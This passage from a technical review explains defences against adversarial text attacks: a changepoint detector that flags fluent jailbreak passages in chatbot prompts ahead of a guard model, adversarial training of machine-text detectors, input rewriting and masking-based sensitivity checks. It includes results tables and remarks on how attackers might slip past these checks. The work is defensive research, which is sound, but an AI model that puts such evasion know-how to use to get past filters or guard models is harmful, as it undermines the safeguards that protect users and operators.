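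$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}).$$

Unlike the negative log-probability used in perplexity, entropy doesn't depend on which token actually follows. If the model spreads probability across many continuations, entropy is high even when the next token is the most likely one.

**Baseline.** Chatbots usually receive a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that comes before the user's message. The detector takes the median entropy over the system prompt, $\hat\mu_0$, as the normal level. It estimates the normal spread, $\hat\sigma_0$, from the median distance to that level, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. Medians keep a few unusual tokens from distorting the baseline. Each entropy in the user's message then becomes

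$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}.$$

**Running sum.** The detector adds up these values but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector uses a method called CUSUM, which dates from 1954. The constant $k$ makes the detector less sensitive to small rises, and the main tests set $k$ to zero.

The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the added passage began just after $W_t$ was last zero.

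Here is an invented example with $k = 0$ and $h = 3$:

| Token | $Z_t$ | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 3.6 (alarm) |

The detector raises the alarm at token 7 and places the start of the passage at token 4. None of the four tokens is very unusual on its own. A single token with a value of 2.5 among otherwise normal ones wouldn't trigger the alarm, because the sum would soon fall back towards zero. The method therefore suits fluent attacks, which may contain no single stretch odd enough for a windowed filter to flag.

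### A test with matched perplexities

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 attack prompts from five attack families, most of them designed to produce fluent text. They drew 1,012 benign prompts from two large collections, one of them multilingual, so that their perplexities matched the distribution of three fluent attack families. This makes whole-text perplexity almost useless by design, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.51. The test can therefore show what other detectors add, but not how well perplexity works on typical traffic.

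The next table compares the changepoint detector with the best of five windowed filters for each model. $F_1$ is the earlier score with $\beta = 1$, which weights precision and recall equally. With equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, flagging every prompt gives an $F_1$ of 0.67, so a useful detector should score higher.

| Model | $F_1$, windowed | $F_1$, changepoint | AUC, windowed | AUC, changepoint |
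|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The changepoint detector was clearly better than the windowed filter on both Llama models and the larger Qwen model. The difference was small on the other models, and the windowed filter had the higher AUC on Vicuna-7B.

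The advantage seems to come mostly from the running sum rather than from entropy. On Llama-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed the same running sum with each token's negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages, and got an $F_1$ of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for entropy. When they flagged prompts by their single highest value instead, the scores fell to 0.73 for negative log-probability and 0.70 for entropy. They still prefer entropy because the system prompt gives it a natural baseline.

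The changepoint detector was also more accurate than a windowed filter when benign text was unusual. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, the researchers replaced the benign prompts with ones of increasingly high perplexity. When the benign prompts had three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks, the AUC of a filter with 15-token windows had fallen from 0.81 to 0.67, and the threshold with the best $F_1$ flagged 99% of benign prompts. The changepoint detector's AUC had risen from 0.84 to 0.90. This is encouraging for services that handle many languages or technical topics, but the researchers set new thresholds for each group of prompts, which a real service might not be able to do.

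The changepoint detector had no lead on unfamiliar attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested the detector on that family. With all five families in the pool, the average $F_1$ was 0.47 for the changepoint detector and 0.48 for the best windowed filter. Both scores are low partly because each test had between three and ten times as many benign prompts as attacks, which lowers precision. The comparison also slightly favours the windowed filters, because the researchers picked the best window size after seeing each result. Even so, the changepoint detector's advantage in the main test may depend on using similar attacks to set the threshold.

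### Locating the added passage

If a detector shows where an attack begins, a service could remove the added passage and answer the rest of the message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recorded where the alarms occurred on Llama-2-7B, with each detector at its best threshold. The percentages are shares of all prompts that triggered an alarm, including benign ones.

| Detector | Only inside the added passage | Partly or wholly before it | Benign prompt |
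|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint | 79.6% | 0% | 20.5% |
| Windows of 1 token | 46.3% | 14.5% | 39.3% |
| Windows of 5 tokens | 39.5% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Windows of 10 tokens | 24.0% | 36.1% | 39.9% |
| Windows of 15 tokens | 38.7% | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Windows of 20 tokens | 17.0% | 37.9% | 45.1% |

The headline figure of 79.6% also depends on how many benign prompts each detector flagged. Among attack prompts that set off an alarm, the alarm was inside the added passage 100% of the time for the changepoint detector, 76% for single-token windows, and 31% for 20-token windows.

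This comparison puts long windows at a disadvantage, because a 20-token window that overlaps the last few words of the request counts as partly outside the passage even if it contains most of the attack. Single-token windows don't have this problem, so the gap between 100% and 76% is a fairer measure of the detector's advantage. The figures also cover only where the alarm occurred. To cut out the passage, a service would need an accurate estimate of where it started, and the running sum may have begun to rise before or after that point.

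### A cheap check before a larger model

Some services use a guard model, a second language model that judges whether a prompt is safe. Running it on every message takes time and computing power. The changepoint detector needs very little extra computation, because the chatbot already calculates the token probabilities when it reads the prompt. The detector can therefore run first and send only suspicious prompts to the guard model.

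Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement with two versions of Llama Guard on 17,297 prompts, 724 (4.2%) of which were attacks. They again chose benign prompts with high perplexity.

| Arrangement | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Guard calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 alone | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | |
| Guard 1 after changepoint detector | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Guard 1 after windowed filter | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
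| Guard 2 alone | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | |
| Guard 2 after changepoint detector | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| Guard 2 after windowed filter | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

With the first guard, the changepoint detector saved 7,301 calls of about half a second each, or roughly an hour of computing. Whole-text perplexity would have saved eight calls. $F_1$ barely changed, but recall fell from 0.85 to 0.82, which means about 20 more missed attacks, while false alarms fell by about 45. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed attack can do.

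The savings of 42.2% and 33.8% are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers looked at the results for many thresholds and chose the one that saved the most calls without lowering the rounded $F_1$. At the thresholds with the highest exact $F_1$, the savings were 22.3% and 16.7%.

In this arrangement, the first detector can only reduce the number of attacks the system catches, because a prompt it lets through never reaches the guard. To catch more attacks, a service could send every prompt to the guard and also act on the detector's own alarms, but this would save no guard calls and would raise more false alarms.

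## Training, rewriting and sensitivity checks as defences

A perplexity filter leaves the model behind it unchanged, so any adversarial text that gets past the filter still works. Adversarial training makes the model itself harder to fool. For an original text $x$ with the correct label $y$ and an edited version $x'$, training adjusts the model to minimise

$$-\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x').$$

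The loss is low only if the model gives the correct label a high probability on both versions.

### What makes a useful training example

The edited texts used for training plausibly need to be natural. If a detector of machine-written text trains on edited texts that are all labelled "machine-written" and all contain a replacement as odd as "testify" for "show", it can lower its loss by treating odd words as a sign of machine writing. This shortcut would work against other clumsy edits but fail against fluent ones.

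Very mild edits are also a problem, because an edit that barely affects the model's answer teaches it very little. The training signal on the correct label's score is proportional to $1 - P(y \mid x')$, which is 0.02 if the model still gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 after the edit. If the edit cuts that probability to 0.30, the value is 0.70 and the signal is 35 times as strong.

This argument has not been established. Morris and colleagues found that training a classifier on TextFooler's edits, or on a smaller, more natural set, did not make it significantly harder to attack. Recent work on detectors of machine-written text gives somewhat better evidence.

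### Training a detector alongside an adversary

Li and colleagues train such a detector together with an adversary (the edit-restoring program described earlier) and call the combined system GREATER. At each training step, the adversary edits machine-written texts to make the detector classify them as human-written. The detector then trains on the original and edited versions, both labelled "machine-written". The adversary also updates its estimates of which tokens matter most, so its examples change as the detector improves.

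The table gives attack success rates from the July 2025 conference version, meaning the share of correctly detected machine-written texts that pass as human after they are altered. The perturbations are changes that a program makes without querying the detector, such as paraphrases and typing errors. CERT-ED, a defence based on random deletions, performed best among the competing defences that were run on all the tests.

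| Test | Ordinary detector | CERT-ED | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations (11 tests) | 33.8% | 14.7% | 1.8% |
| Attacks by five other programs | 60.1% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| GREATER's own adversary | 96.6% | 62.2% | 46.1% |
| All 17 tests | 45.2% | 15.7% | 5.5% |

Training against one adversary helped against many other kinds of change. The paper's headline lead of 0.67 percentage points understates the gain, because it compares GREATER's average attack success rate across all attacks (5.53%) with the rate for OUTFOX, another defence, on perturbations alone (6.20%). On those perturbations, GREATER averaged 1.78%. But GREATER's own adversary still fooled the trained detector almost half the time, so the low overall average depends on the mix of attacks.

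These rates also leave out human writing that the detector wrongly flags, so a detector that flagged every text as machine-written would have an attack success rate of zero. In a test on Urdu, GREATER had an accuracy of 66.2% and an $F_1$ of 74.9%. If this $F_1$ treats machine-written text as the positive class, the detector correctly identified machine texts making up about 50% of the test set and human texts making up only 16%. If the test set had equal numbers of each, the detector would have wrongly flagged about two thirds of the human texts. Its accuracy on German was higher, at 72.9%.

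Two other experiments are relevant to the argument about mild examples. When Li and colleagues raised the adversary's query budget during training from the lowest setting to the highest, the success rate of paraphrasing against the detector fell from 10.8% to 3.5%. When they instead trained the detector on a fixed set of adversarial texts, paraphrasing still succeeded 34.1% of the time after six passes through the data. Both results are consistent with the idea that a model stops learning from examples it already handles well, but neither experiment separates the effect of the examples' strength from that of their naturalness.

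### Undoing edits instead of stopping early

A later, stronger edit may make an earlier one unnecessary. Stopping at the first success would leave the earlier edit in place, but GREATER's restoring step removes it.

Suppose a detector gives a text a probability of 0.85 of being machine-written, and three edits lower this by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 in turn. The last edit brings the probability to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.50, and the label flips. Undoing the 0.05 edit raises the probability only to 0.45, so the program restores the original word. Undoing the 0.10 edit as well would raise it to 0.55, so that edit and the 0.30 edit stay. The final text has two changed words instead of three.

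Li and colleagues ran the adversary against an ordinary detector with and without the step that undoes edits. Undoing edits reduced the share of changed tokens from 11.3% to 7.3% and the average rise in perplexity from 85 to 35. The success rate stayed at 96.6%, but the number of queries doubled from 31 to 63. About a third of the edits were therefore unnecessary, and removing them achieved much of the effect of a perplexity limit without blocking any successful attack.

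The comparison covers only the attack and doesn't show whether a detector trained on the cleaner texts is better than one trained on the rougher ones. The training data is also less clean than these figures suggest. When the adversary fails to fool the detector, there is no successful version to keep, and the detector trains on the most heavily edited one. These failures become more common as the detector improves, so later training probably includes many over-perturbed texts.

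### Training on whole-text rewrites

In *Fight Poison with Poison*, Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) object that replacing individual words can produce unnatural phrasing. Their system, REACT, trains a detector on rewrites of whole passages. A small language model writes them, guided by examples of human-like and machine-like text from a growing pool.

REACT is designed for few-shot training, with only 32, 64, 128 or 256 labelled texts. The detector trains on these normally before REACT adds the rewrites. REACT labels all the rewrites as machine-written, including those based on human texts, and gives them half the weight of the originals to keep them from dominating the training.

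It also compares the detector's internal representation of each text with that of its rewrite. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the two, the additional loss is

$$\begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.9 - c) & \text{if the original is machine-written,} \\ \max(0,\; c - 0.3) & \text{if the original is human.} \end{cases}$$

The detector should represent a machine-written text and its rewrite similarly, but a human text and its rewrite very differently. Since the human text and its rewrite cover the same subject, the detector can't tell them apart by topic and has to rely on differences in style.

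Duan and colleagues tested REACT on four datasets, with three random training samples of each size. REACT's average $F_1$ was 93.72, compared with 88.77 for GREATER, the best of the eight competing methods. Four attacks that edit, paraphrase, translate or rewrite the text had an average success rate of 10.04% against it.

REACT outperforms GREATER mostly when the training sets are smallest. With 32 examples, the average $F_1$ across the datasets was 91.2 for REACT and 77.6 for GREATER. With 256 examples, the averages were 96.4 and 95.9. GREATER wasn't designed for such small training sets, and the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with thousands of examples.

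RAID was much harder than the other datasets. REACT's average $F_1$ on it was 86.0, and the attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time. With 32 training examples and a false positive rate of 1%, REACT caught only 33% of RAID's machine-written texts. Fast-DetectGPT, which uses a language model's token probabilities and needs no training on labelled texts, caught 70%. A school that wants to avoid false accusations and has few examples might do better with Fast-DetectGPT.

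After training on the OUTFOX dataset (which shares its name with the rival defence), REACT correctly classified 86.6% of texts from HC3, a dataset unfamiliar to it. The five other trained detectors averaged between 35% and 53%. One of them, RADAR, scored exactly 35.40% for every training size and sample, possibly because of a fault in the test, but the other four also did little better than guessing.

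### Do natural examples train better detectors?

The REACT paper also tests the argument about natural examples more directly. Duan and colleagues replaced the guided rewrites with ones from a plain prompt that asks for human-like text. Three raters had scored samples of both kinds from 1 to 5 for how human they seemed. The guided rewrites averaged 3.56, the plain ones 2.99, and real human texts 3.73.

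The next table shows the average attack success rate for each version of the detector. The RAID row covers only the two larger training sets, because the ordinary detector was too inaccurate when trained on the smaller ones for the rate to be meaningful.

| Dataset | No adversarial training | Plain rewrites | Guided rewrites, no similarity loss | Full REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectRL | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
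| OUTFOX | 19.5% | 12.7% | 11.7% | 5.1% |
| SemEval | 25.0% | 14.8% | 14.6% | 11.7% |
| RAID (128 and 256 examples) | 37.0% | 61.7% | 34.5% | 18.5% |

On RAID, the detector was much easier to fool after training on plain rewrites than with no adversarial training. It may have learned to recognise the style of those rewrites and then missed better ones. On the other three datasets, training on plain rewrites helped, but less than training on guided ones.

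This is probably the best available evidence for the argument, but it has gaps. The guided rewrites draw on a pool that grows during training, so they may be more varied as well as more natural. Natural examples also weren't enough alone, since on RAID, guided rewrites without the similarity loss barely improved on ordinary training.

REACT and GREATER both add a lot of computation to training. They also classify each document as a whole, so they can't identify which parts of a mixed text a machine wrote. Both papers describe other languages as a remaining challenge, which *Learning From Dictionary* (2026) addresses with an adversary that swaps in words from translation dictionaries.

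### Rewriting the input

A defence can also repair the text before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. In 2023, Gupta and colleagues trained a language model, T5, to reverse adversarial edits. Given "Spotless performance by the actor", for example, it should return "Perfect performance by the actor".

They ran TextFooler on the training texts and saved every intermediate version, not just the final one. If $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_k$ are the successive versions of a text $x$, the rewriter $R$ learns to satisfy

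$$R(\hat{x}_i) = x \text{ for every } i, \qquad R(x) = x.$$

The intermediate versions matter because an attacker's search has to pass through them. If the rewriter reverses each edit as it appears, the attacker's program gets little sign of progress. The second condition keeps the rewriter from damaging ordinary text.

The table shows how often TextFooler failed against a BERT classifier. The attacker could make unlimited queries to the whole system, including the rewriter.

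| Task | No defence | Adversarial training | Rewriter | Accuracy on ordinary text, before and after adding the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment (SST-2) | 4.8% | 5.7% | 24.0% | 92.4% → 92.0% |
| Film sentiment (MR) | 10.7% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 84.2% → 84.3% |
| News topics | 18.2% | 19.1% | 73.0% | 94.9% → 94.7% |
| Inference (MNLI) | 1.1% | 2.7% | 16.1% | 83.5% → 83.0% |

The rewriter worked well on news but let most attacks through on the other tasks. It clearly beat adversarial training, but the version tested had almost no effect, so the result doesn't show that rewriting is better than a stronger method like GREATER's.

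The rewriter gave almost no protection against BAE on SST-2, where the share of failed attacks rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because BAE selects replacement words differently from TextFooler, whose edits the rewriter learned to reverse. BAE's more fluent replacements are probably also harder for the rewriter to identify. The low validity of BAE's texts in the reader survey suggests that some of these attacks shouldn't count as successes.

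Because the rewriter is separate from the classifier, it can protect models it wasn't trained with. The rewriter trained on SST-2 raised the share of failed attacks on another classifier, RoBERTa, from 5.0% to 25.1%. It transferred less well to other tasks. On news, it raised the share from 18.2% to 30.8%, while a rewriter trained on news reached 73.0%. On natural language inference, it raised the share only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

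Larger rewriters did much better. Across five attacks on SST-2, an average of 20.4% of attempts failed with no defence, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter rewriter and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The largest is small by current standards, so a modern model might do better still. Rewriting adds a delay, about 95 milliseconds per text even with the 220-million-parameter version used in the main tests. An attacker could also target the rewriter, which Gupta and colleagues expected to be difficult but did not test.

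### Masking words to test stability

*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) looks for signs of an attack inside the classifier instead of in the fluency of the text. Tuck and Verma started from the idea that adversarial texts tend to lie close to a classifier's decision boundary, where small changes have large effects, so they expected the classifier's internal representation of such a text to be unstable too.

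The method works as follows:

1. *Represent the text.* The classifier turns the text $T$ into a list of numbers, $e(T)$, by averaging the values in its last layer.
2. *Rank the words.* GPS uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how much each word matters to its answer.
3. *Mask them one at a time.* For each of the 20 most important words, GPS replaces the word with a blank and measures how far the representation moves:

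$$s_k = 1 - \cos\left(e(T),\, e(T_{\setminus k})\right).$$

4. *Classify the pattern.* A small neural network reads the sensitivity and importance scores in word order and decides whether the text is adversarial.

On average, masking a word moved the representation 1.89 times as far in adversarial texts as in ordinary ones. The ratio was almost the same when GPS masked random words, so the instability doesn't seem limited to the words the attacker changed. Choosing important words to mask still improved detection considerably. The next table gives average accuracy over three datasets and two classifiers, with equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary texts. The rival detector measures how sharply the classifier's loss can rise near the text.

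| Attack | GPS | GPS with random words | Loss-sharpness detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83.2% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| TextFooler | 89.4% | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepWordBug (changes letters) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 84.9% |

Tuck and Verma describe GPS's accuracy as over 85%, but it was lower in five of the six tests with BERT-Attack and fell to 75.5% in one. GPS is weakest on BERT-Attack's replacements that fit the context, which are probably also hard for a perplexity filter to detect, and strongest on misspellings, which a filter can often catch. It still detected most of the BERT-Attack texts, so it could be a useful addition to a filter, although the paper doesn't compare the two.

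An accuracy of 89% on a balanced test can also mean many false alarms in practice. If the errors were split evenly between ordinary and adversarial inputs, GPS would flag about 11% of ordinary inputs, far more than the 1% false-alarm rate allowed for some of the perplexity filters.

GPS usually transferred well to new datasets. A detector trained on Yelp reviews had an $F_1$ of 0.88 on both Yelp and IMDB film reviews. Transfer between attacks was less reliable. When Tuck and Verma trained GPS on DeepWordBug's misspellings and tested it on BERT-Attack, its $F_1$ fell from 0.94 to 0.65, slightly below the score from flagging every text.

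The method needs access to the classifier's gradients and a supply of labelled adversarial texts, so an outside user of a commercial model couldn't run it directly. Masking fewer words requires less computation, and the method kept over 98% of its performance when it masked five words instead of 50.

If closeness to the decision boundary explains the instability, GPS should work best against attacks that stop at the first success or undo unnecessary edits, because these leave the text only just across the boundary. An attacker could then reduce the instability by editing further, though the text would become somewhat less fluent. The tests don't show whether this is true, because none of the attacks they include was designed to fool both the classifier and GPS.
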